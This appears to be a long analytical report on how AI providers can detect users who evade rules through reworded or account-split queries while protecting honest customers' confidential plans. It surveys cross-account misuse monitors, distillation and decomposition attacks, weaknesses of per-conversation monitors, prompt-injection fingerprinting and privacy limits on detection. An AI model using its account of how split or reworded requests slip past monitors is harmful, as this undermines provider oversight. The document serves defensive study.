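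Evidence that links accounts depends less on the text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, roughly 670 each. Anthropic traced the campaigns partly through network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. The drug company's log entry in the first section has no field for a network address, so a provider would have to record more about every customer to use network addresses as evidence. Linking accounts would not help against operator A, which has only one account.

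### The limit that honest look-alikes set

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) gives a formula for how much detection is limited by honest users whose queries resemble evasive ones. Its examples are students who all send the same problems before a homework deadline and a company whose scripts send templated prompts from several accounts.

Suppose an honest group that behaves exactly like the attackers appears in a fraction π of weeks. A detector that catches the attackers with probability β will also flag the honest group with probability β, so it raises a false alarm in at least πβ of all weeks. If the overseer accepts false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks, then

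β ≤ α / π

If honest activity looks the same as the attackers' in one week out of five, and the false alarm rate can't exceed 1%, the detector can catch the attackers at most 5% of the time.

The limit applies only if the two groups are identical in everything the detector measures. Operators A and B have the same times, counts and safety scores, so better statistics on those fields will not separate them. A detector that also records which product each question describes could do better, but it would need the confidential text.

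### Why a monitor of single conversations misses a series

Most safety monitors score one conversation at a time. If operator A starts a new chat for each of its 60 rewordings, the monitor scores 60 separate chats, each with one licensing question and one refusal. None of them looks alarming on its own.

*Magnet* (2026) identifies this lack of memory as the main weakness of current misuse detection, because a user can build a harmful capability from tasks that each look innocent. It recommends tracking what each user has got the system to produce over time, separately from any judgement of intent. This approach makes sense for something like attack code, which accumulates in pieces, but it fits operator A less well, because A gains little until one of its wordings is approved.

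The simplest form of memory is to check each user's most recent queries together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) compares this with keeping up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts, however old they are. The second method detected harmful users better because ordinary requests did not push the evidence out of memory. The tests covered users with 10 to 400 earlier queries.

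Keeping 30 prompts per user also exposes less than keeping a full log. But for operator B, those 30 would be the worst-looking half of its questions, possibly without the ones that explain them. The method requires the provider to trace every query to the right user. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) concludes that a provider needs independent evidence, such as reliable links between accounts or proof that a user has authorisation, to combine strong protection with few wrongful refusals.

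### How a cross-account monitor works

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that compares requests from different accounts as they arrive. The paper cites a case in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against 30 targets through tasks that each looked small and innocent. Anthropic discovered the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. The monitor is meant to connect such evidence while an attack is still under way.

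Each new request goes through five steps:

1. A language model scores the request, together with the conversation so far, for suspicion from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, e.
3. The software compares e with the centre of every existing cluster and finds the most similar one. If even that similarity is below a set threshold, it starts a new cluster. Otherwise the request joins the cluster and shifts its centre slightly.
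4. The cluster stores the request and its score in a buffer, which omits exact duplicates and ranks its contents by suspicion.
5. If there is enough evidence, a language model reviews the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones from related clusters, then allows or refuses it.

The review in step 5 takes place if the new request has a high score, but not one high enough for an outright refusal. It also takes place if the highest scores in the buffer add up to more than a threshold and enough of them are individually high. Several moderately suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review that none would have triggered alone.

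Clusters also make the search fast. If a provider had 1.2 million earlier requests in 5,000 clusters, the software would compare each new request with the 5,000 cluster centres instead of all 1.2 million requests. Clio sorts a whole sample at once, which would take too long to repeat for every message. Brown and colleagues report that their monitor adds negligible delay to about 99% of traffic, because few requests reach the final review.

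The buffers require the provider to keep the text of suspicious requests from many customers. If the monitor handled licensing questions, operators A and B would probably end up in the same cluster. The final review of one of A's requests could then include B's inhaler plan as evidence, and A's rewordings could lead the model to refuse a question from B. A provider could prevent this by clustering each operator's requests separately, but it would then miss operators that work together.

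### What the monitor caught and whom it refused

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 simulated cyberattacks, each split across accounts. They mixed the attack conversations with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones from public collections of coding and web tasks. They compared the monitor with a standard one that ran on the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, but processed only one conversation at a time. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

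| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The cross-account monitor raised fewer than half as many false alarms as the standard one when catching 85% of attacks in the larger test, but its false alarm rate of 4.30% is still high. In one example of that test, with 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, this rate would mean about 1,170 wrongful refusals. Real attacks are probably rarer than one conversation in 100, so there would be even more wrongful refusals for each attack caught. If wrongful refusals fell at random, an operator with 60 harmless conversations would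 have about a 93% chance of at least one.

The claim that the cross-account monitor finds misuse up to 31% sooner appears to come from the larger test, where the number of harmful steps before detection fell from 37.2 with a standard monitor to 25.4. The cross-account monitor also caught more attacks, 85.0% compared with 68.3%. Brown and colleagues count a missed attack as caught at its end, so missing fewer attacks also improves a monitor's detection time. Some of the 31% may therefore come from catching more attacks, and the gain in speed on attacks that both monitors caught could be smaller.

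Six testers tried to defeat the monitor over two months, and it also caught ordinary attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards, because the testers reused variants of the same request across accounts. This unplanned result is more relevant to operator A. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. More activity within one conversation improved detection only up to a few thousand tokens.

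The exercise also revealed a problem for operator B. In an earlier version of the monitor, ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused many false alarms. In response, Brown and colleagues removed duplicates and showed the final model only the most suspicious examples. This would help less with operator B's questions, because they are all different and may all have elevated scores.

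Brown and colleagues say that the monitor helps against split attacks but does not solve the problem, and that its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. They tested it on hacking exercises, where the pieces of an attack serve one technical goal, so the same error rates may not apply to questions about drug licences.

### Early alarms and refused requests

A monitor can correctly flag a conversation as harmful but do so at the wrong moment. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, 2026) tested this on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents. In some, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests within one conversation. Each harmful transcript has a "harm window", which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that achieves the user's goal.

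At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A first alarm between those messages counts as well timed, while one at message 1 has no basis yet and one at message 71 comes too late.

The table shows the results on split tasks for four monitors, all using Google's Gemma 4 model. Each monitor could flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

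| What the monitor judges | Harmful transcripts flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, with no earlier context | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation so far | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, in light of the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that one model picks out and another scores | 93% | 50% |

Monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first flag inside the window in only 33% to 50% of cases. Most of the other first flags came too early, often at harmless preparatory steps. These figures are somewhat inflated because Pramod and colleagues chose the best alarm threshold after seeing the test results. With a threshold fixed in advance, the share of well-timed flags was about 12 percentage points lower on average.

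An early alarm may be useful if it only leads to continued monitoring, but if it opens an operator's records to a reviewer, it exposes a company that has not yet done anything wrong. The monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation caught the most harmful transcripts, but it would also expose such companies most often.

The monitors also handled refusals badly. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful transcripts and edited the copies so that the agent refuses. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful. One monitor typically gave the refusal message a suspicion score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10.

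This is a serious problem for operator B, whose log contains many refusals. Each one shows that the safeguard worked, but a monitor of this kind might treat it as further evidence of harm. An overseer looking for evasive querying can't ignore refusals either, since operator A's persistence after them is the main sign of what it is doing. It would be better to record each refusal as a separate event and check what the operator asked next, without adding the refusal to a general harm score.

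A single model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results in the benchmark, and language models also marked where the harm began in the split tasks. When two models marked the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message only 67.5% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap between how often transcripts were flagged and how often they were flagged at the right time is too large to come from labelling errors alone.

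### How Anthropic uses Clio to find abuse

Clio's safety results come from real traffic. Besides the spam network in the first section, Tamkin and colleagues describe two other cases. In one, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to get Claude to engage in sexually explicit role-play. In the other, heavy traffic from several accounts led staff to people reselling access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in all three cases.

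Clio found some of this activity even though the wording varied enough to evade text-matching software. Staff used the clusters as a starting point and investigated the accounts before banning them. In the role-play case, they acted because the accounts were coordinated. Anthropic generally does not remove an account for a single piece of explicit content.

In Clio's safety runs, which drop the minimum cluster size and the final audit, authorised staff can trace a cluster to individual accounts. A few designated members of the safety team can then read, in a secure environment, conversations flagged as breaking Anthropic's rules. Clio's other two privacy layers are instructions to the model to omit private details, and they no longer hide who is involved once staff can look up the account. The main protections left are limits on access and Anthropic's policy of not penalising anyone automatically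 because of a cluster.

Clio can also help honest users by showing where safety scores are wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning a sample of 500,000 conversations was, then compared those ratings with the safety classifiers' flags, cluster by cluster. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Among the disagreements, the classifiers had flagged harmless conversations about choosing a profile picture and missed translations of explicit material. A provider could run the same check on licensing questions before it treats operator B's raised scores as evidence, because those scores would be weak evidence if honest questions about licences generally score high.

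All three abuse cases involved misconduct on Anthropic's service that broke its own terms. Operator A has so far only asked questions. The offence under the licensing rule would be an unlicensed sale, which would happen elsewhere.

### Evidence that could tell operators A and B apart

Clio cannot determine intent, and Tamkin and colleagues point out that it also has no record of what users do after a conversation ends. Any system that has only the query log has the same limits. The table lists evidence that could distinguish the two operators and where an overseer would find it.

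| Evidence | Operator A | Operator B | Where it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes between questions | The name for the product | The dose, device or trial | In the log, if the text survives |
| Whether it disclosed its purpose | Calls the inhaler a sample, a refill or an accessory | Says that it plans an inhaler and wants to stay within the law | Partly in the log, but company records are needed to check the claim |
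| Whether it stopped when refused | Asks about the same sale again | Drops that version and asks about another | Partly in the log, which does not show whether the company dropped the plan |
| What it did after the answers | Sells the inhaler without a licence | Applies for a licence or abandons the project | Sales records and the regulator's files |
| Whom else it asked | Looks for another adviser who will say yes | Takes the refusals to a lawyer or the regulator | Letters and emails |
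| Why staff sent the questions | Internal messages discuss getting round the rule | Internal messages discuss complying with it | Company records |

Of the six kinds of evidence, only the first is entirely in the log, and three are entirely outside it. The evidence outside the log is also the strongest, because anyone can type that they want to obey the law, but applying for a licence takes money and months of work. If an operator runs agents on the provider's model, the log may contain some of this evidence too, such as a tool call that files an application or takes an order for inhalers.

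An overseer can still measure what the first row describes. A language model could extract the product, dose, device and proposed use from each question, and software could count how often these change. The studies above did not test this method on questions about rules, so a provider would need to try it first on invented cases, including some where honest companies reword a question because the first answer was unclear or wrong.

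The strongest evidence may also arrive too late. Operator A might not sell its first inhaler until months after its last question, so an overseer that wants to prevent the sale has to act on weaker evidence from the log. Outside evidence could help sooner with operator B. Once B has applied for a licence, a drug regulator can confirm the application from its own files without reading any of the 60 questions.

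## Revealing a suspect record while keeping the rest closed

Ideally, an overseer would get a report that names operator A and reveals nothing about the other 19,999 operators. Differential privacy cannot produce such a report, because it limits what is revealed about every operator, including the guilty. Other designs protect only the innocent, keep records sealed until suspicious matches build up, or compare requests without showing their text. Most of these designs work poorly for operator B, whose honest questions look much like operator A's.

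### The limit that differential privacy sets on detection

Suppose a report hides each operator with (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and an overseer accuses operator A whenever the report falls in some set E. Let x be the log with A's 60 rewordings and x′ the same log without A. The detection rate β is the probability of E under x, and the false-alarm rate α is its probability under x′. The definition then gives

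β ≤ e^ε × α + δ

At ε = 1, with a 1% false-alarm rate and a negligible δ, the overseer can detect A at most 2.7% of the time. This limit holds for any analysis of the report, because it covers every possible E.

In practice, the overseer has to distinguish A from an honest operator that also sends queries. Swapping one operator's records for another's squares the factor to e², which raises the limit on the detection rate to 7.4%. If 10 of the 20,000 operators are evaders, a test at that limit would detect fewer than one on average and wrongly flag about 200 honest companies.

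Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, prove a similar result for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for one log and "no" for another that differs by one record. A test with δ = 0 must then give the wrong answer at least 1 / (1 + e^ε) of the time on one of the two logs.

| ε | Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms | Lowest possible error rate on the worse of the two logs |
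|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 48% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 12% |
| 3 | 20% | 4.7% |
| 4.5 | 90% | 1.1% |

A provider could choose ε = 4.5 to allow 90% detection, but the report would then protect operator B very little too.

Urania, the system from Liu and colleagues, protects only single conversations, so the limit on the detection rate is looser for a whole operator. For an operator with 60 conversations in Google's Gemini image study, the guarantee weakens to ε = 2.4, which limits the detection rate to at most 11% at a 1% false alarm rate.

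A private report can still show that evasion is becoming more common. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) says that finding outliers conflicts with protecting privacy, and proposes publishing noisy counts of outliers instead of identifying them. If the number of operators with long runs of refused queries rose from 40 to 80, noise of scale 1 would barely obscure the change. The overseer would know that something was wrong, but not that A was involved.

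### Guarantees for the innocent only

One way around the limit is to guarantee privacy only to innocent people. *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) does this for an agency searching for terrorists in a network of contacts. Each person is either a target or protected, and their private data is their list of contacts. The privacy definition compares only networks that have the same targets and differ in one protected person's contacts. The agency can therefore name targets outright, while readers of its list learn little about any protected person's contacts.

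The search has three steps:

1. The agency starts from one known target and investigates that person's contacts. Each time it confirms another target, it investigates that target's contacts too, until it has checked them all.
2. To find a separate group, it scores everyone it has not yet investigated by closeness to the confirmed targets, such as the number of contacts they share, and adds Laplace noise to each score.
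3. It investigates people in order of their noisy scores until it finds a new target, then returns to step 1.

Only the noisy search for new groups uses up the privacy budget. If the agency finds k groups, the total ε is k − 1 times the ε of one search, no matter how many people it investigates.

Kearns and colleagues tested this on a network of 235,710 film actors linked by shared films, with simulated targets. They used ε = 0.05 for each new group, and the total stayed low enough that no protected person's data could double the probability of any outcome. When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search found almost as many as an ordinary search. It found fewer than the ordinary search when there were several large groups, and both searches found few targets when all the groups were small.

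This method assumes that the agency already knows one target, that its investigations always reach the right answer, and that outsiders cannot tell whom it has investigated. An overseer may not know any evader to start from. Operator A also works alone, so links between accounts would not lead to it. More fundamentally, the method treats who is a target as a fixed fact, separate from the private data. But Operator A is an evader because of what it asks and why, and Kearns and colleagues leave open the case in which private data determines who is a target.

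The promise also covers only what the final list reveals. An agency that investigated everyone and published only the targets would satisfy it perfectly, with ε = 0. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that an investigation is itself a loss of privacy, which they call intrusion, and that their method can reduce disclosure while increasing intrusion. That would be bad for operator B, because a reviewer who reads its inhaler plan and clears it still knows the plan.

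### Guarantees for whatever looks normal

Asif and colleagues use the data itself to decide which records to protect, so they need no separate investigation. They call a record an anomaly if at most β records, including itself, lie within a set distance of it, and normal otherwise. Publishing a list of normal records to protect would reveal something about the rest of the data, so their definition, sensitive privacy, fully protects any record that is normal or would become normal if up to k records were added or removed. Protection weakens as a record becomes more isolated.

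Suppose each operator has one record of how often it repeats refused questions, and let β = 50, k = 5 and ε = 0.25. If an operator's record is unique and only nine others are near it, even the best test with ordinary differential privacy would misclassify it 44% of the time. A test with sensitive privacy would misclassify it less than once in 8,000 times.

The gain is large, but a record counts as "normal" here only if it is common, whether or not the operator is innocent. In the earlier example, 40 operators, including A and B, had sent at least 25 related queries and received mostly refusals. If their records lie close together and far from everyone else's, the test treats all 40 as anomalies. Operator B then loses full protection because few honest companies behave as it does.

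The guarantee also weakens when an overseer asks about many similar operators. If the overseer asked about all 40 at ε = 0.25 each, the total ε could reach 10. Asif and colleagues assume a trusted curator who can read every record to run the test. A provider could use sealed hardware for that role, but this would not change which operators look unusual.

*DPOAD* (2022) reduces the protection of anomalies in stages. Data owners first release heavily protected versions of their data, and an analyst returns information about which records look unusual. The owners use this information to adjust the noise, so later results are more accurate for abnormal records. This method would expose operator B for the same reason.

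### Sealing records until enough matches build up

Threshold disclosure keeps a record encrypted until a set number of suspicious matches has accumulated. It usually relies on secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir introduced in 1979. To require 25 matches, software creates a curve

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₂₄x²⁴

where s is the decryption key and the other coefficients are random. Each match gives the overseer one point on the curve. Any 25 points determine the whole curve, and so the key. With only 24 points, every possible key still fits equally well, so the overseer learns nothing about s.

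Researchers at Brave, a web browser company, used secret sharing in STAR (2022), a system for collecting statistics from browsers. Each browser encrypts its report with a key derived from the report's content and attaches one share of that key. A second server helps derive the key, so the collecting server can't test guesses about a report's content on its own. Shares from browsers that send the same report are points on the same curve. Once the collecting server has enough of these shares, it can recover the key and read the report, while rarer reports stay encrypted.

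STAR enforces a minimum group size through encryption. An attacker who guesses a report's content can send copies of it to find out whether anyone else has sent it, much as planted conversations can defeat Clio's minimum. STAR also suits popularity statistics better than enforcement, because it reveals what many people have in common, while an overseer looking for operator A wants to know what one account does repeatedly.

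In August 2021, Apple proposed a system that counted matches for each account. It was meant to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photos that people uploaded to iCloud, Apple's storage service:

1. The phone computes a fingerprint of each photo with NeuralHash, software designed to give the same result after small changes such as resizing.
2. The phone compares the fingerprint with an encrypted list of fingerprints of known abuse images. It can't tell whether there was a match.
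3. It uploads the photo with a "safety voucher", which contains an encrypted share of a key and an encrypted low-quality copy of the photo.
4. Apple's servers can use the shares only from matching photos. After about 30 matches, they can decrypt the vouchers for those photos, but not for the others.
5. An Apple employee checks the matches before the company reports the account.

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. Privacy groups and security researchers were more worried that governments could pressure Apple to add other images to the list, which users could not inspect. Within weeks of the announcement, developers also extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced unrelated images with identical fingerprints.

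Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In an August 2023 letter to a child-safety group, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's private iCloud data would create new openings for data thieves. He added that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Secret sharing cannot resolve that objection, because it controls how many matches are needed to open a record but not what counts as a match.

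An AI provider's model already processes each request to answer it, so checking those requests is a smaller change than scanning photos on a phone. But a provider could expand its list of suspicious subjects just as quietly. A threshold of 25 would protect an operator that asked about licensing a few times, but it would open the records of A and B on the same day.

### Why exact matching fails on reworded text

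Threshold disclosure works best when software can recognise identical items under encryption. Changing "sample" to "refill" in operator A's question produces an entirely different hash. If each question's hash determined its curve, as in STAR, A's 60 rewordings would put one point on each of 60 curves, so none would reach the threshold.

More tolerant matching helps with spelling mistakes and inconsistent formats, but it doesn't recognize different entries with related meanings. Duddu and He give an example of three parties with lists of prescribed drugs. The first list has warfarin and aspirin, the second clopidogrel and naproxen, and the third heparin and diclofenac. An exact comparison finds nothing because the lists have no drug in common, although all three contain drugs that carry a bleeding risk.

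A provider could have a language model reduce each question to a standard label before hashing it. Operator A's reworded questions might then all get the label "new form of a licensed drug", and exact matching could count them. But operator B's questions would probably get the same label. More detailed labels might separate the two operators, but they would also reveal more about B's plan and make it easier for A to change its label by rewording.

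### Comparing fingerprints instead of text

A fingerprint that changes only slightly when someone rewords a text avoids this problem. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, present such a system for Microsoft, whose separate AI services may not share users' prompts with each other. It is meant to let one service warn the others about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. BinaryShield makes a fingerprint in four steps:

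1. It replaces names, account numbers and other identifying details with general placeholders.
2. It turns the remaining text into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. It keeps only the sign of each number, recording 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise.
4. It flips some of these bits at random, keeping each bit with probability e^α / (e^α + 1).

The setting α controls the noise. In the main tests α was 2, which flips about 12% of the bits, or 92 out of 768. A service that receives a fingerprint compares it with those in its own log by counting the bits that differ. Two fingerprints made separately from the same text would differ in about 161 bits because of the noise, while two random ones would differ in about 384. The software counts a pair as a match if the number of differing bits is below a chosen cut-off, and reports only the number of matches.

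Gill and colleagues had a language model paraphrase known attacks, then tested whether the fingerprints still matched. BinaryShield's F1 score was 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older method that depends more on the exact words. In a log of 100,000 entries, BinaryShield ranked the right paraphrase first 79.2% of the time. Ordinary embeddings without privacy protection did so 85.3% of the time, but searching them took about 38 times as long.

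These results suggest that a provider could use such fingerprints to keep counting operator A's rewordings after deleting their text. But the harmless pairs in the F1 test were prompts on unrelated subjects. An honest company that asks many questions about one drug, like operator B, is a much harder case, and BinaryShield would probably link its questions too.

### What a fingerprint can reveal

Embeddings can reveal much of the original text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues trained a model to guess a text from its embedding, then repeatedly correct the guess by comparing its embedding with the original one. They recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, but were less successful with longer ones. Operator B's inhaler question is only 25 tokens long, so anyone who stole its embedding might be able to recover the question word for word.

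BinaryShield's fingerprints contain less information than full embeddings, which should make reconstruction harder. Gill and colleagues did not test reconstruction attacks, so nobody knows how much harder. In the formal privacy guarantee they describe for the random flipping, α applies to each bit separately. Two texts could differ in all 768 bits, so the guarantee for a whole fingerprint can be as weak as ε = 768 × α, or 1,536 at α = 2.

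The table shows the results at other settings in a log of 50,000 entries.

| α for each bit | Bits flipped | Right match ranked first | Largest ε for the whole fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0% | 77 |
| 0.75 | 32% | 14% | 576 |
| 1 | 27% | 44% | 768 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 73% | 1,152 |
| Ordinary embedding | None | 86% | No limit |

Even at α = 0.1, where matching fails completely, the worst-case guarantee is far too weak to mean much, so any real protection has to come from the difficulty of reconstructing the text.

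An attacker may be able to confirm a guess without reconstructing anything. A competitor that suspects operator B of planning an inhaler could write the likely question, run it through the same public embedding model and compare the result with a stolen fingerprint. If the guess were exactly right, only about 92 bits would differ, far fewer than for an unrelated question. Removing the company's name would not prevent this, because the competitor is testing a guess about the plan.

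A provider that uses fingerprints only internally could make such guesses much harder by scrambling every embedding with the same secret key before taking the signs. A suitable scramble, such as a random rotation, keeps the fingerprints of similar texts similar. Someone who stole the fingerprints without the key could still see which ones resembled each other, but could not easily test a guessed sentence. The provider should store the key separately and delete the fingerprints when the counting period ends.

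### A two-stage review

Even a good test produces many false alarms when evasion is rare. Suppose 10 of the 20,000 operators are evading a rule, and a test catches 90% of evaders while wrongly flagging 1% of honest operators. It would flag nine evaders and about 200 honest operators, so about 4% of its flags would be right.

A second test can remove most of these mistakes. The first test could use counts and fingerprints, so that nobody has to read the text. A language model on sealed hardware could then examine the flagged operators' requests and release only a yes or no for each. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, the results are:

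| Stage | Evaders flagged | Honest operators flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first test | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| After the second test | 8 | 2 | 80% |

The second test misses about one more evader but spares 198 honest companies a human review. It also takes little compute, because the language model examines about 209 operators instead of 20,000. At about 11 seconds per answer, the speed Duddu and He measured, it would take roughly 40 minutes, or longer if the requests were long.

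These error rates may be optimistic. Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor had a detection rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 4.3%. At those rates, the first test would flag about 860 honest companies. A second, independent test with the same rates would still flag about 37 of them, along with seven evaders.

### When both tests make the same mistake

The calculation assumes that an honest operator flagged by the first test is no more likely than other honest operators to fail the second. This assumption is probably wrong for operator B. The first test flagged B because it kept returning to a refused subject, and a language model that processes the same 60 questions may flag them for the same reason.

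Suppose some of the 200 wrongly flagged operators are look-alikes such as B, and the second test flags 90% of the look-alikes but only 1% of the others.

| Look-alikes among the 200 | Honest operators still flagged | Share of final flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 80% |
| 20 | 20 | 29% |
| 100 | 91 | 8% |
| 200 | 180 | 4% |

In the last row, the second test achieves almost nothing. For operator B itself, the chance of a second false flag rises from 1% to 90%.

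An overall error rate can hide this problem. Wrongly flagging 180 of 19,990 honest companies gives a false-alarm rate of only 0.9%. A provider could truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate below 1% for a second test that flagged nine out of ten companies like B. Testing on ordinary traffic would reveal little of the problem, because most honest operators rarely ask about the same rule more than a few times.

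The two tests should therefore use different evidence. If the first counts related questions and refusals, the second should ignore both and check whether the operator changes its plan or only rewords its questions. With 100 look-alikes, reducing the share flagged by the second test from 90% to 10% would cut the number of honest companies left under suspicion from about 91 to about 11. A regulator's confirmation that a flagged company has applied for a licence would also be independent evidence.

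When an overseer tries both tests on invented honest companies, the most useful result would be the share of companies failing the first test that also fail the second. If that share is high, the second test does little to protect companies like B, however accurate it is for other companies.

The first test's list also needs protection. A competitor or litigant who saw it would learn that operator B repeatedly asks about something a rule forbids, even if the second test later clears B. The list should stay inside the sealed hardware, and the program should delete the names of cleared operators as soon as the second test finishes.

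## Rules for access to an operator's confidential records

Even after good automated tests, some operators remain flagged, and a person must either read their requests or drop the matter. Rules can limit who reads the requests, how many they read and on what grounds, and can let the operator object. American tax and securities regulators have used such rules for decades, because companies send them confidential questions about what the law allows.

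### What makes a product plan a trade secret

US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 1839) sets two tests for a trade secret. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive sets similar tests, including reasonable steps to protect the secret.

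Operator B's inhaler plan clearly has value while competitors don't know about it. It is harder to show that B took reasonable measures to keep the plan secret, because its staff typed it into another company's system. Sharing a secret does not normally end its protection if the recipient has a duty to keep it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no such duty loses the property right in it.

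Suppose a competitor got the plan from the provider's log and B sued. The competitor's lawyers would ask what B's contract let the provider do with the text. B's case would be stronger if the contract required short retention, few reviewers and secrecy, and weaker if an employee had entered the plan through a personal account whose terms let human reviewers read it. B therefore has a legal reason to demand strict log terms even if it trusts the provider.

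Trade-secret law gives operator A less protection. The EU directive makes an exception for revealing misconduct or illegal activity to protect the public interest, and US law protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation to the government.

### What business contracts allow

OpenAI's services agreement, as of June 2025, allows it to use a business customer's content only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. The last two purposes allow OpenAI to review content for misuse. An older contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, classed all customer content as confidential and limited access to staff and contractors who needed it and had agreed to keep it secret. OpenAI also promised to make reasonable efforts to warn a customer before a legally required disclosure or an account suspension.

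The older contract set no standard of evidence that OpenAI had to meet before reading a customer's requests, and did not require OpenAI to tell the customer afterwards. It also capped most damages at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or acted deliberately. If B paid $50,000 a year and an ordinary mistake exposed a plan worth $10 million, B could recover at most $50,000.

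Anthropic's rules for its most capable models, described earlier, are more specific about who may read stored requests. A general promise of confidentiality does not include a standard of evidence, notice after a review or a right of reply, so an operator that wants any of these should ask for it in writing.

### How the IRS publishes tax rulings

A company that is unsure how US tax law applies to a planned deal can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a letter ruling. Under the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 6110*, the IRS must publish these rulings after deleting identifying details, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025) gives the current procedure for applicants:

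1. The company describes the plan in full and attaches the relevant contracts. An officer with personal knowledge of the facts declares under penalty of perjury that they are true and complete. The company's lawyer cannot sign this declaration.
2. The company lists any earlier requests that it or a related company made on the same or a similar issue, including withdrawn ones.
3. It tells the IRS what to delete. If it wants more than names, addresses and identifying numbers removed, it must bracket the words and give a legal ground for each deletion.
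4. After issuing the ruling, the IRS mails the company a notice with the text it intends to publish.
5. The company has 20 days to object. The IRS sends its final answer within 20 days of receiving the objection, and generally ignores deletions that the company did not propose before the ruling.
6. If the company still disagrees, it can petition the US Tax Court within 60 days of the notice, anonymously if appropriate. The court can close parts of the hearing to the public.
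7. The IRS publishes the ruling 75 to 90 days after the notice, or later if there is a court case.

A company whose deal is unfinished can ask the IRS to delay publication. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notice and time requirements; actions to restrain disclosure* (2008) allows a delay of up to 180 days from the notice, or 360 if earlier publication would probably interfere with the deal. It also lets a company go to court if the IRS has not answered its objection within 50 days of the notice.

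The IRS tells its staff to consider whether the "appropriate community" might recognise the applicant, which for a steel company means all steel producers. This is a better test for operator B than whether a stranger could identify it, because the readers B fears are other drug companies. The IRS also tells staff to replace exact dates with general periods, such as "3 months", where a date could identify the company.

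A company cannot have a passage removed just because it is embarrassing. In *Anonymous v. Comm'r*, an organisation wanted to keep the public from seeing an IRS examination report's entire section on private inurement, which means insiders benefiting from a tax-exempt body's money. The Tax Court held that section 6110 did not allow the IRS to delete the entire section.

The law also lets anyone ask a court to identify the applicant if an outsider contacted the IRS about the ruling before it was issued. The court must identify the applicant if the evidence reasonably suggests impropriety or undue influence.

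The penalty for a leak is weak. The government owes damages, of at least $1,000, only if an employee deliberately failed to make a required deletion. It would owe nothing if an employee carelessly missed a deletion and exposed B's plan.

### How the SEC delays publication

A company can ask staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, for a no-action letter. In this letter, the staff say that they would not recommend enforcement against the plan as described. The procedure is in the eCFR's *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*:

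1. The company describes its plan and names each section of the law and each rule that it is asking about.
2. It may ask the SEC to keep the letter and the reply confidential for up to 120 days after the reply, and must give reasons.
3. If the staff agree, the SEC publishes both documents when that period ends.
4. If the staff refuse, the company has 30 days to withdraw its letter. The staff then send no reply, and the letter stays in the SEC's files unpublished.
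5. If the company does not withdraw, the letter and any reply become public.

The CFTC, which regulates US derivatives markets, also allows a delay of at most 120 days.

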